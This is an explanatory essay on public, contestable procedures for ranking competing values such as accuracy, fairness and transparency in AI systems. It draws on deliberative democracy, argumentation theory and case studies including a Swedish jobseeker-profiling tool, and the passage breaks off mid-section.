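# Open and contestable procedures for setting value priorities in AI development

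## What does it mean to set value priorities openly?

People who build or buy an AI system often have to put one value above another, such as accuracy above explainability. Open and contestable procedures require them to make those choices in public, state their arguments, involve the people affected, and provide a way to challenge the result. The idea draws on two older fields, deliberative democracy and argumentation theory.

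Software that predicts reoffending is a clear example of such a choice. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) describes how judges in many American states can consult an algorithm that uses facts such as age, criminal record, job and housing to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Somebody has to pick the score at which the software labels a person "high risk". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people come before the court and 200 of them would reoffend if released. A low cut-off flags 150 people who would reoffend and 150 who would not, while a high cut-off flags 100 who would reoffend and 50 who would not. The high cut-off therefore wrongly labels 100 fewer people but misses 50 more who would reoffend.

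No statistic shows whether that exchange is worth making. If the developers simply choose the setting that produces the fewest errors, they will pick the high cut-off, which produces 150 errors against 200 for the low one. Minimising total errors means counting a wrongly flagged person and a missed offender as equally bad. Anyone who thinks a missed offender is more than twice as bad should prefer the low cut-off. The developers may never have discussed this weighting, or noticed that there was anything to discuss, but the courts will still be applying it.

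The choice of data and inputs has similar effects. COMPAS, a commercial tool of this kind, does not use race as an input, but Petersen relates the criticism that it predicts reoffending for more African Americans than European Americans because it uses low income, unemployment and housing in high-crime areas. In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a report for the Nuffield Foundation, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical bail algorithm that is highly accurate on average but wrongly classes black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The hypothetical algorithm's workings are a trade secret, so defendants can do little to challenge its score. A court that adopts such a tool puts average accuracy above equal treatment, even if its judges don't realise it.

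### Conflicts, priorities and dilemmas

Whittlestone and colleagues use "value" to mean a goal or ideal that people endorse on reflection and defend to one another, rather than just a desire or a pattern of buying. A value conflict occurs when serving one value means serving another less well. Whether values conflict depends on the system. Efficiency and privacy are compatible in many settings, but they conflict in a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model on patient records. A value priority is a decision about which value to serve less well, and by how much, when values conflict in a given system. The amount matters because the cut-off in the court example could be set at many different points.

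People other than a system's customers often have an interest in its priorities. The same Nuffield report gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose algorithm forecasts each person's medical, educational and care needs precisely enough to sell fully individual cover. Its customers get a better product, but the fortunate among them lose their reason to support public services, which harms people who never bought a policy. All of these people are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by a system.

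Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a genuine dilemma as a case where a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and where neither obligation overrides the other. In Plato's example, one obligation does override the other. Someone who has borrowed a weapon ought to return it, but if the owner has lost his mind, preventing harm plainly comes first. In Sartre's harder example, a student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940 wants to join the fight, but he is also his mother's one consolation in life.

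Conflicts between rules are hard to settle with a single fixed ranking because the right order seems to change with the case. Preventing a grave harm outranks keeping a promise, but a weighty promise may outrank preventing a slight harm. A single rule can also conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and the duty to save a child applies equally to both. AI developers face a much milder version of this problem with fairness. Several plausible definitions of fairness are precise enough to program, but it is often mathematically impossible to optimise for all of them together, so a team that puts fairness first still has to decide which definition to use.

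Philosophers have long disagreed about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave none, and opponents of dilemmas point out that not knowing which of two duties prevails does not show that neither does. On either view, a development team has to act without knowing which duty prevails, so it does not need to settle the dispute first.

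Incommensurability, a related idea, holds between two options when it is not determinately true that one is better or that they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mentions the choice between studying law and studying philosophy as one that can feel like this. An earlier edition of the entry explains the reasoning with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be, so they are not equal either.

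The same test works on software. Take a hospital that compares an opaque diagnostic model with a less accurate one whose reasoning doctors can follow, and finds neither better. If half a percentage point of extra accuracy for the opaque model would leave the doctors just as torn, the two were probably not tied to begin with. A sceptic can reply that one model is better and the doctors merely don't know which. The practical difference is that uncertainty of that sort might yield to more evidence, whereas more evidence will not find a winner among incommensurable options. (Usage varies. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the senses of the word a "jumble of loosely related ideas", and the 2015 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry called options "incomparable" and kept "incommensurable" for abstract values.)

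### Which conflicts force a choice

Some conflicts between values disappear once someone specifies the values more precisely, and Petersen calls these conflicts superficial. For example, a company may refuse to reveal what goes into its sentencing algorithm because the details are a trade secret, so accuracy seems to exclude transparency. But transparency need not mean that everyone sees everything. If it is enough for a court's auditor to inspect the inputs, the court can have both.

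For conflicts that remain after terms are defined more clearly, Whittlestone and colleagues offer three categories in the Nuffield report. In a true dilemma, the values themselves conflict, as when Antigone cannot bury her brother without disobeying the king. A dilemma in practice exists only because of current limits on technology, time or money. They put accuracy and explainability here because the most accurate models tend to be complex and hard to follow, but the two ideals are compatible in principle, and researchers have begun to develop methods that make models more transparent without making them less accurate. In a false dilemma, there is a third option that someone has overlooked or chosen not to mention, as when a company announces that privacy must be sacrificed without having studied how to reach its goal while preserving privacy.

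Better engineering removes fewer decisions than this scheme might suggest. A hospital that wants the diagnostic model this year must accept the current trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so it has to decide which matters more, just as it would in a true dilemma. If it waits for better methods, patients go without a more accurate diagnosis in the meantime. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) treat this as a separate conflict between present and later benefits. How a conflict is classified is also worth contesting, because a developer that wants to release a product has an interest in calling the conflict unavoidable.

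### Why lists of principles leave the priorities unset

Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many lists of AI principles, but most of the lists don't rank the values they contain. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) analysed 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and counted 49 different principles. Nearly all the guidelines included transparency, and more than four in five included privacy and fairness, but the three kinds of publisher stressed different principles.

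| Share of guidelines that mention the principle | Public bodies (14) | Expert bodies (14) | Private bodies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Accountability | 78.6% | 85.7% | 58.3% |
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| Contestability | 50% | 57.1% | 8.3% |

The sample is small and entirely in English, and 8.3% of the private guidelines is one document. The zero for freedom slightly overstates the gap, because five private bodies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. A count of mentions shows what publishers thought worth including, which is weaker evidence than a ranking. Still, the pattern is suggestive. Rudschies and colleagues observe that private bodies tended to list principles for which a technical fix or a law already existed.

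They also object to the common practice of treating the principles that appear most often in the lists as the core of AI ethics. This is a crude form of aggregation (combining individual votes or rankings into one collective result), and its outcome depends on who published most. Four earlier reviews had looked for a common core, and the only principle all four agreed on was justice or fairness.

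Whittlestone and colleagues argued in their 2019 paper on principles that a longer or better list would not solve this. Nearly anyone can endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. A pledge not to build autonomous weapons does commit its signatories, but it covers one sector and many people disagree with it. Firm general rules can also exclude useful systems. A committee of the UK House of Lords had declared it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Some algorithms that diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors cannot meet that standard, and patients might reasonably want them anyway. Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that the field turn from collecting principles to studying the tensions between them in concrete cases. They drew a comparison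 with medical ethics, where even the strongest advocates of principles accept that people also need an account of how to balance them. Without such an account, they warned, a list can make it look as if its signatories have settled a debate they have only postponed.

Petersen looked for a ranking of values and found none worked out in detail. The closest was a 2020 European Commission document that described AI as a means to human flourishing, progress and innovation. This can be read as placing those three aims above the rest, but it gives no guidance when privacy conflicts with transparency, or flourishing with innovation. His search predates the model constitutions some developers have since published, which set out the principles they want their AI models to follow, so it is evidence only about the earlier guidelines. He also rejects the cautious answer that nobody should use an AI system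 whose values conflict, because people would then probably never use AI.

### Three demands on a procedure

If the lists do not set the priorities, somebody sets them case by case. An open procedure for doing this must meet three requirements. First, the decision must be transparent, so that outsiders can see which value was compromised, how much and why. This is usually done through a decision record, a published account of the options, arguments, priorities and reasons behind the decision. Second, people must be able to argue with the decision. This requires reasons specific enough to dispute, and contestability, the ability of people outside the deciding group to challenge a decision, get an answer and, if warranted, have the decision changed. Third, affected people must take part in making the decision.

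A procedure can easily meet one of these conditions and miss the others. Suppose a hospital polls its patients on whether privacy or faster diagnosis matters more, then chooses without publishing how it used the answers. The patients have taken part in a limited way, but a ticked box gives no reasons that anyone could respond to, and patients cannot see how the hospital decided. Suppose instead that the hospital asks three experts for a ruling and publishes it in full, with no route of appeal. Patients can read why privacy lost, but they had no say and cannot get a reply. Or suppose the hospital's engineers, lawyers and managers debate the question in private for a day. They may argue very well, and some may change their minds, but the patients are absent and never learn what the arguments were.

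Hospitals could fix each of these problems, though the demands can conflict. For example, a patient may speak more frankly about an illness if the transcript won't be published. Designing the procedure therefore also involves value conflicts.

### The two fields behind the idea

Deliberative democracy is a body of political theory about what makes a collective decision legitimate when the people bound by it disagree. It holds that voting is not enough and that people should first deliberate, which means giving each other reasons in a discussion where they may change their minds. Joseph Bessette usually gets credit for the term, which he used in 1980, and political scientists took it up widely in the 1990s. In Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's version, the reasons must be ones that others could accept and understand, and the decision binds everyone for now but stays open to later challenge.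 Since millions of people cannot hold one conversation, practitioners often convene a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble a population, which learns about the issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. In their Nuffield report, Whittlestone and colleagues recommended public deliberation for conflicts over AI, and noted that in 2019 such consultations were not yet well established.

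Argumentation theory, a field shared by philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, studies which arguments a reasonable person can still accept when some of them conflict. Suppose people make three arguments about the sentencing tool. The first is that the court should use it because it predicts better than judges do. The second is that the court should not use it, because a defendant cannot answer a score whose inputs are secret. The third is that an independent auditor could inspect the inputs and report errors to the defence. The second argument attacks the first, and the third attacks the second, so the first is acceptable again unless someone finds a fault in the auditor. People can draw these attacks as an argument graph and use fixed rules to check which arguments remain acceptable. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on a person's values. Someone who ranks accuracy far above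 a defendant's right of reply will not think the second argument defeats the first, even without an auditor.

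## Why use a procedure instead of a formula or an expert?

Since people rank values differently, somebody has to decide whose ranking an AI system will follow. A formula or an expert could do this faster and more cheaply than a public procedure. The case for using a procedure anyway rests on four premises:

1. Some choices between AI systems are between incommensurable options, so neither calculation nor further evidence will identify the best one.
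2. Reasonable people disagree about values, and none of them can prove their own ranking to the others.
3. Whoever makes a decision owes the people bound by it a justification that they could accept.
4. If nobody can show that a decision is correct, its justification has to come from the way people made it.

The conclusion is that people should make such decisions through a fair and open procedure. The argument can hold without the premise about incommensurable options, because even if one system is better, people with other priorities may never accept the proof. It can also hold without the premise about disagreement, because people with the same priorities can face two options that those priorities do not rank.

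### When neither option is better

*AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) gives the example of a city choosing a system for allocating scarce public housing. A deep-learning model is the most accurate option, but it uses applicants' social media data as well as official records. A simpler model uses only records that applicants have agreed to share. It is slightly less accurate but treats groups more evenly. A transparent points system treats groups equally but is less accurate still. The fourth option is to keep the existing first-come, first-served queue.

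A few simple rules shorten the list. The city can drop the queue, because the simpler model is more accurate and treats people more equally. If the city refuses to use data without consent, it can also drop the deep-learning model. It can reject any option that does worse than another on every reasonable reading of a vague word such as "fairness", even if people disagree about which reading is right. That leaves the simpler model and the points system. The city cannot use these rules to choose between them, because each is better on a different value.

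The simpler model and the points system may not be equally good either. The test with the lawyer and the clarinettist, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument, applies here too. If the two were equally good, a slightly more accurate version of the simpler model would be better than the points system. Suppose the officials judge that neither the simpler model nor the points system is better, and still judge that neither is better once the simpler model is made slightly more accurate. If they are right, the original two are not equally good.

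*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this reasoning cannot distinguish incomparable options from options that are hard to rank because "better than" is vague. The distinction matters to theories of value, but it doesn't help the city choose, since a vague comparison produces no winner either. The sceptic's reply, that one system is better and the officials just don't know which, is more damaging because it leaves the premise about incommensurable options plausible but unproven.

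De Fine Licht and Folland draw on earlier philosophers to give two reasons why the city should not toss a coin instead. First, the city would have no reason to give a family that would have got a home under the other system. Second, repeated random choices can make things worse. Suppose the city already runs M+, tosses a coin between M+ and P, and switches to P. The next year it tosses a coin between P and the older M, and M wins. Nobody could rank the two options in either toss, but the city now has a worse system than the one it started with.

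### When people cannot agree

Disagreement about values would remain a problem even if someone discovered the true moral theory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, bases this point on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. People hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to produce agreement. A developer that built a powerful system around one moral doctrine would therefore be imposing it on everyone who disagreed, even if the doctrine was right. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles "widely held to be fair".

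Gabriel describes three ways to look for principles to guide AI. The first is to find an overlapping consensus, where people accept the same principles for different reasons. For example, one person may support human rights because life is sacred, and another because rights tend to reduce suffering. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want safe systems and, more tentatively, that they would want some human control and would oppose large gaps between winners and losers. The third is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or through discussion and voting.

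These approaches support open procedures to different degrees. A philosopher can work out alone what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and a researcher can look for an overlapping consensus in published documents. Only discussion and voting require other people to take part. Gabriel wants them to take part mainly for the sake of legitimacy, because a principle can be well justified without anyone having endorsed it. He adds that legitimacy may matter less for weaker systems than for those that make decisions on a national or international scale. His argument is therefore much stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for software that plans shifts in a warehouse.

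### How a procedure can justify its result

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished procedures by whether there is a separate standard for judging their results. When people divide a cake, the standard is equal shares, and they can meet it by having the person who cuts take the last piece. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but no trial can guarantee that. This is imperfect procedural justice. A fair bet has no separate standard for who should end up with the money. If everyone joined freely and nobody cheated, any result is fair. This is pure procedural justice, and it requires people to actually carry out the procedure, so nobody can defend a distribution of money by showing that a fair game could have produced it.

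If M and P are incommensurable, the city's choice resembles the bet, and the city can properly adopt whichever system a fair procedure selects. If one of them is in fact better, the choice resembles the trial, and the city needs a procedure that is good at finding the better system and correcting mistakes. Since the officials cannot tell which situation they are in, their procedure should be both fair to the participants and open to appeal.

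But a lottery can be perfectly fair and still give the losers no reasons. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American political philosopher Joshua Cohen both make reasons a requirement. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion without coercion, where the better argument decides. Cohen argued in a 1989 essay that a democratic outcome is legitimate only if it could result from free and reasoned agreement among equals. Both accounts concern what people could agree to, so a real meeting can only approximate them. Under either account, officials must still defend the points system with reasons that a rejected applicant could weigh and dispute.

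If neither option is better, it is unclear what reasons people could find by deliberating. Sometimes they find considerations the officials had missed. For example, applicants whom an earlier system had wrongly rejected might explain why they need to be able to check their own points, and this could change how much weight everyone gives to transparency. Participants may also invent a third option. If they remain divided, de Fine Licht and Folland favour a vote after the discussion, so that those who lose have at least heard the other side's case and had a chance to answer it.

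### Hard choices throughout development

In the housing example, the choice is between finished systems. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that developers face similar choices while they are still building. The paper takes the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for choices between options that are "on a par". Such options are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang was writing about one person's decisions. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups of stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political.

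Dobbe and colleagues trace many of these choices to vagueness. "Safe" is vague like "heap", since nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap. One view is that an exact boundary exists but people don't know where it is, which encourages developers to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Another is that there is no fact about where the boundary lies, so no specification could capture everyone's values. Critics who think this often reject a system outright. A third is that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word, which leads developers to adopt agreed definitions of fairness and measure outcomes against them. Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete, because watching people's behaviour may violate their privacy, rejecting a system doesn't establish what would be better, and technical definitions of fairness can differ from what the public means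 by the word.

They identify a dilemma at each of four stages. The last column below applies these dilemmas to the housing system.

| Stage | Dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the system's purpose | Including more people, or reaching a workable specification | Should people who are not yet on the waiting list have a say? |
| Choosing what the model represents | Leaving out features that matter, or including ones that should not count | Should the model record domestic violence, which some applicants may not want on file? |
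| Optimising and testing | Meeting the specification, or working well in actual use | Does the model still work once applicants learn how to raise their scores? |
| Putting the system into use | Letting people leave, or giving them a voice in changing it | Can applicants ask for a human caseworker, or only send in complaints? |

Early choices limit later ones. If the model has no input for domestic violence, people who later debate how much each input should count cannot give it any weight.

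Dobbe and colleagues think deliberation should be a goal of AI safety in its own right. Most developers would treat it as a means to safety, consulting people to write a specification and then building a system that meets it. But no specification written in advance can be complete, because safety depends on how a system interacts with its users and with institutions, and the system also changes the practices around it. People must therefore remain able to object to the system, have it changed or leave it. Dobbe and colleagues add that developers should keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists during design.

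The paper's argument that no specification is ever finished is convincing, but it does not quite show that deliberation is the goal. A family that wrongly loses its home is harmed however well everyone deliberated. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a system which prevents further deliberation is unsafe because nobody can correct mistakes discovered later. The framework is also conceptual, and the paper presents no trial of it.

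### What a weighted score can settle

A weighted score is the most direct alternative to deliberation. The evaluator scores each system on each value, multiplies each score by a weight for that value's importance, and adds up the results, with the weights summing to 1. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) offers a careful version of this method, called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). It compares two hypothetical diagnostic systems on a scale from 1 to 4. System A scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness, and System B scores 3, 4 and 4.

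If w is the weight on accuracy, A's total is 4w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 2w. B's total is 3w + 4(1 − w), or 4 − w. The split of the remaining weight between privacy and fairness doesn't matter, because each system's privacy and fairness scores are equal. System A wins when 2 + 2w is greater than 4 − w, or when w is above two-thirds.

| Weight on accuracy | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
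| 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | B |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | A |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | A |

Moving the accuracy weight from 0.6 to 0.7 reverses the result, even though neither system has changed. In the paper's example, B wins in four of five clinical settings, and A wins narrowly in the emergency department, where accuracy matters most. The calculation is useful because it makes a hospital's disagreement precise, since anyone who prefers A has to defend giving accuracy more than two-thirds of the total weight.

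The scores are also open to dispute. The framework uses ordinal scores, which rank systems without measuring the distance between them, but adding the scores treats every step as the same size. Suppose an evaluator thinks the accuracy gap is worth two steps and gives A a 5. At an accuracy weight of 0.6, A now beats B by 3.8 to 3.4, although the weights and the order of the systems on each value have not changed.

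A weighted sum usually lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another, but some values cannot be traded off this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates James Griffin's idea of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. The 2026 framework therefore excludes systems that violate basic values such as dignity before it scores the rest. Stakeholders also deliberate about the weights, and the framework includes a test of how far the ranking depends on them and a record of the reasoning. In its best form, it is therefore already a procedure that includes a formula. The paper warns of false precision and says that no rule can show which weights are correct.

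### More theory, more evidence or better experts

Medical researchers have looked for other ways to settle value conflicts. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviewed 115 studies and found 44 such conflicts. The most common, which 16 papers discussed, was between accuracy and transparency. Some of the studies proposed adding an ethical theory to existing design methods, and others gathering more evidence about what people value.

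A navigation aid for people with dementia that lets users choose their own route may leave them lost or walking into traffic, but one that directs every step takes away some of their independence. One proposal for resolving this conflict uses Martha Nussbaum's theory of human capabilities, which concerns what a person is really able to do and be. Under this proposal, autonomy would take priority over safety if that gave the user more valuable capabilities. This is better than a bare list of principles because it explains why one value should take priority. But as Victor and Bélisle-Pipon point out, someone who rejects the theory has little reason to accept its answer.

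Theories may also contain their own weights. De Fine Licht and Folland use the principle that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equally large benefit. To decide how much worse, they adjust the weighting until it gives consistent results across standard philosophical examples. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but the people affected by an AI system may judge the examples differently.

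More evidence can resolve misunderstandings. Two people who both want "privacy" from a home-care robot may mean different things. One may want it to stay out of her bedroom, while the other wants it to delete its recordings. A survey would reveal this, and a designer could perhaps satisfy both. A survey can also show how much independence people with dementia would give up for safety, but not whether they should, or what to do when they disagree.

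Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict. The navigation aid could have settings for people with different priorities. A hospital that wants an explainable model only so that somebody is accountable for errors could make somebody accountable in another way. These solutions are worth trying first because they require the least sacrifice. But settings don't help a patient who wants both accuracy and transparency from a model that cannot provide enough of either. Some patients may also want an explanation for its own sake, as a matter of dignity, so treating transparency as only a means to accountability is itself a decision about values.

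The remaining alternative is to leave the decision to experts. Unlike most patients, they can judge whether a model will stay accurate in a new hospital, and they are legally responsible if it fails. They can know how accurate a model is without knowing how much accuracy is worth, but defenders of the current system reply that doctors and administrators can speak for their patients. Palmer and Schwan (2023), in *More Process, Less Principles*, doubt this because experts have their own interests and have to imagine what patients want. Experts may also miss things that are obvious to people on the ward. For example, a device that lets immobile patients feed themselves replaces a nurse's help, but it also takes away the nurse's company.

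Palmer and Schwan would have patients, nurses and administrators deliberate together about which values matter most, but medical staff and administrators would keep the final say. This is a sensible division of labour when the disagreement is about facts. But decision-makers still owe people a justification, so experts who overrule patients on a question of values should have to explain why.

### Objections to relying on a procedure

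Choosing a procedure also requires value judgments. Somebody has to decide who takes part, whether all votes count equally and how large a majority must be. People who disagree about privacy may disagree about these questions too, and a second procedure for settling them would raise the same questions again. Gabriel acknowledges this risk of regress, which voting paradoxes make worse.

Somebody must also choose a formula's weights or appoint an expert, so the regress is no reason to prefer either to a procedure. People can also accept the same procedure for different reasons. One person may support equal votes because they are fair, and another because they keep the peace. The rules can allow for their own amendment, so the first version only has to be good enough to start with. These replies stop the regress in practice but not in principle. Giving everyone a say is itself a value, and none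 of the replies refutes someone who sincerely believes that only doctors should make decisions about medical AI.

A fair procedure can also produce an unjust result. In a mini-public of 50 people, 3 might belong to a minority for whom a face-recognition system makes five times as many errors. The other 47 could listen carefully, give their reasons and still vote to use it. On a purely procedural view, the result would be fair because everyone followed the rules. Cohen and Habermas could object that the minority had no good reason to accept the result, but the majority may sincerely believe that it did.

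The usual answer is to put some results off limits. Gabriel suggests human rights as a constraint, Palmer and Schwan use the law and medical codes of ethics, and the 2026 scoring framework excludes some systems before it adds up any scores. Pure procedural justice then applies only to the remaining options. This is a concession, because somebody has to choose the limits, and Gabriel finds a trade-off there too. Rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support worldwide. He also warns that today's moral beliefs may contain serious errors, so people need to be able to revise the limits as well.

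Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objects to the ideal of consensus. She argues that conflict between groups is permanent and that every agreement reflects who had the power to set its terms. Calling the agreement reasonable makes it harder to see whom it left out. Her alternative, agonistic pluralism, treats opponents as legitimate adversaries who keep contesting each other's positions without expecting to agree. Suppose a government invites citizens to discuss how explainable its welfare-fraud model should be. The government has already decided to have a model, so people who oppose having one have lost before the discussion starts. Dobbe and colleagues note that the AI scholar Kate Crawford has endorsed Mouffe's idea as a design ideal for engineers.

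Defenders of procedures can answer part of Mouffe's objection, because deliberation does not have to end in consensus. A group can vote, publish the minority's reasons and leave the decision open to challenge. Dobbe and colleagues go further and treat dissent as necessary feedback, since it can show that a system's specification needs to be changed or rejected. These measures address hidden conflict better than hidden power. Publishing an objection gives the objector no control over the company that owns the system, and Dobbe and colleagues mention concerns that organisations increasingly co-opt participatory design. To meet Mouffe's objection fully, a procedure would have to let participants change the question, including by recommending that nobody build the system, and someone other than the developer would need the power to enforce their answer.

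## How does such a procedure run from start to finish?

*Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) describes a complete procedure, with three phases and eight steps, for public bodies that use AI. An agency may start with a vague complaint, such as "this model is a black box", but it has to end with a decision that outsiders can read and challenge.

| Phase | Step | What the agency does |
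|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the conflict | 1. Define the values | Decides what each value means for this system and how to measure it |
| | 2. Classify the conflict | Works out which values conflict, and whether deeper values lie behind them |
| 2. Narrow the options | 3. Eliminate | Removes systems that are clearly worse than another |
| | 4. Improve the technology | Looks for changes that would ease the conflict |
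| 3. Decide among the rest | 5. Deliberate | Discusses the remaining options with the people affected |
| | 6. Decide and carry out | Takes a vote or similar, publishes the reasons and plans how to monitor the system |
| | 7. Hear appeals and revise | Lets people challenge the decision and reviews it regularly |
| | 8. Enforce | Gives an oversight body the power to check all of this |

Step 2 depends on a distinction between derivative and fundamental values. A derivative value matters because it serves another one, as when an agency wants an explainable model only because the law requires its officials to give reasons. A fundamental value does not rest on a deeper one. De Fine Licht takes his fundamental values, which include legality, accountability and help for the worst-off, from constitutions and the norms of public administration.

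Analysts handle conflicts between derivative values in phase 2, while conflicts between fundamental values go to deliberation in phase 3. Whoever classifies the conflicts therefore decides which ones the public gets to discuss, so an agency should publish its reasons for the classification too.

### Three rules for shortening the list

The elimination rules in step 3 expand on the ones that shortened the city's list of housing systems. Suppose a council wants software that predicts which restaurants have hygiene problems, so that it can inspect those first. The council wants the software to be fair to poor and rich districts, but "fair" could mean that needless inspections are equally common in both, or that missed hazards are equally common in both. The figures in this example are invented.

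| System | Correct predictions | Explanations | Gap between districts in needless inspections | Gap between districts in missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Partial | 4 points | 6 points |
| B | 76% | Full | 6 points | 3 points |
| C | 74% | Full | 6 points | 3 points |
| D | 80% | Partial | 7 points | 9 points |
| E | 81% | None | 4 points | 6 points |

The dominance principle removes any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. It removes C, because B is more accurate and equally good on everything else.

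Supervaluationism, a theory from the philosophy of vagueness, counts a statement containing a vague word as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. If the two readings of "fair" are the only acceptable ones, this rule also eliminates D, which is less fair than A on both and no better in any other respect. The rule cannot rank A against B, because each is fairer than the other on one reading.

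The third rule is the economist Amartya Sen's idea of maximality. An optimal option is at least as good as every alternative, and nobody can identify one unless they can compare all the options. An option is maximal if no alternative is better than it. A and B are both maximal, even though nobody can rank them. De Fine Licht uses this rule to remove any system that is determinately worse than another.

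It isn't obvious that the third rule, maximality, removes anything the first two have missed. If dominance, with or without a vague word, is the only way to show that a system is determinately worse, then maximality only confirms that A and B are both rational choices. To remove more, somebody first has to judge how much accuracy is worth, which the rule cannot settle. System E, for example, is one point more accurate than A but gives no explanations. Many people would call that a bad exchange, and if they are right, E is worse than A overall and maximality removes it.

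Some of de Fine Licht's illustrations leave out a condition that the rules need. In one, the agency excludes a system because it consistently explains its results less well than another. The exclusion is only safe if the system is also no better at anything else. Otherwise, the council would have to drop A because B gives fuller explanations, even though A is more accurate.

### Six conditions for deliberation

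If several systems survive, the agency moves on to deliberation. The conditions for deliberation come largely from work on health care, where insurers and health services have to refuse some treatments and people disagree about which refusals are fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an answer called accountability for reasonableness, set out at length in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002). On their account, a refusal is legitimate if it meets four conditions. The decision-makers must publish the decision and its grounds, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and hear appeals and revise decisions when new evidence or arguments appear, and somebody must enforce these three conditions.

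De Fine Licht's list has a counterpart to each of these conditions and two additions, inclusion and fair cooperation, for which he draws on political philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson, Nancy Fraser and Philip Pettit. He says that he chose the least controversial criteria, where theories and institutional practice overlap most. In an AI project, the six conditions require roughly the following:

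1. Publicity: the agency publishes what the system is for, how it compared the options and what it gave up.
2. Relevance: participants argue from evidence and from values that everyone has reason to accept, rather than from self-interest alone.
3. Inclusion: the people affected take part, including groups that such meetings usually leave out.
4. Fair cooperation: participants respect each other, get comparable speaking time and receive help if the subject is new to them.
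5. Appeal and revision: people can challenge the decision, and the agency reviews it as evidence and values change.
6. Enforcement: an outside body can hold the agency to the other five.

The relevance condition can be hard to apply. A jobseeker who says "I need this course" has given a self-interested reason. To meet the condition, she has to restate it as a claim about people in her position, which lawyers and managers regularly do at work. De Fine Licht accepts that some participants will need help arguing this way, as well as lessons on what different kinds of AI can do. He also counts testimony that offers no new argument. For example, a group that describes how an earlier system treated it may persuade others to give more weight to a consideration they already accept.

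### The Swedish jobseeker tool

De Fine Licht tries out the framework on BÄR, a tool the Swedish Public Employment Service used to help decide who got a place on Prepare and Match, a programme of training and guidance. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) had already studied the tool in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, using interviews, internal documents and the agency's test results. They looked at the first version of the programme, which went nationwide in 2021. The agency introduced a second version in April 2023.

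The tool contains a neural network trained on 1.1 million profiles of past jobseekers. The network uses age, gender, education, earlier unemployment, postal area and similar data to estimate a person's chance of finding work within six months. The tool combines this estimate with the length of the person's current unemployment and places the person in one of three groups: too near the job market to need the programme, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market and in need of a closer assessment. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but under their guidelines they are supposed to follow the recommendation in most cases. They have to contact a special group inside the agency to overrule a refusal.

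People cannot directly follow how a neural network reaches a prediction, so the agency uses LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model for one prediction and lists the factors that seem to have mattered most. Jobseekers see the top four. The agency refused Berman and colleagues access to the model, so they relied on earlier research, which had found that methods like LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. The one definite fault they found was that the agency had programmed the tool to list length of unemployment first for everybody, while telling each jobseeker that the listed factors were the main ones "in your case".

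### Running the eight steps on it

The employment service never ran de Fine Licht's procedure. He reconstructed afterwards how it might have gone, and he states that the agency had none of the deliberative machinery in place when it launched the tool. (A summary table in his paper describes a committee and an appeal system in the past tense, but these are proposals.)

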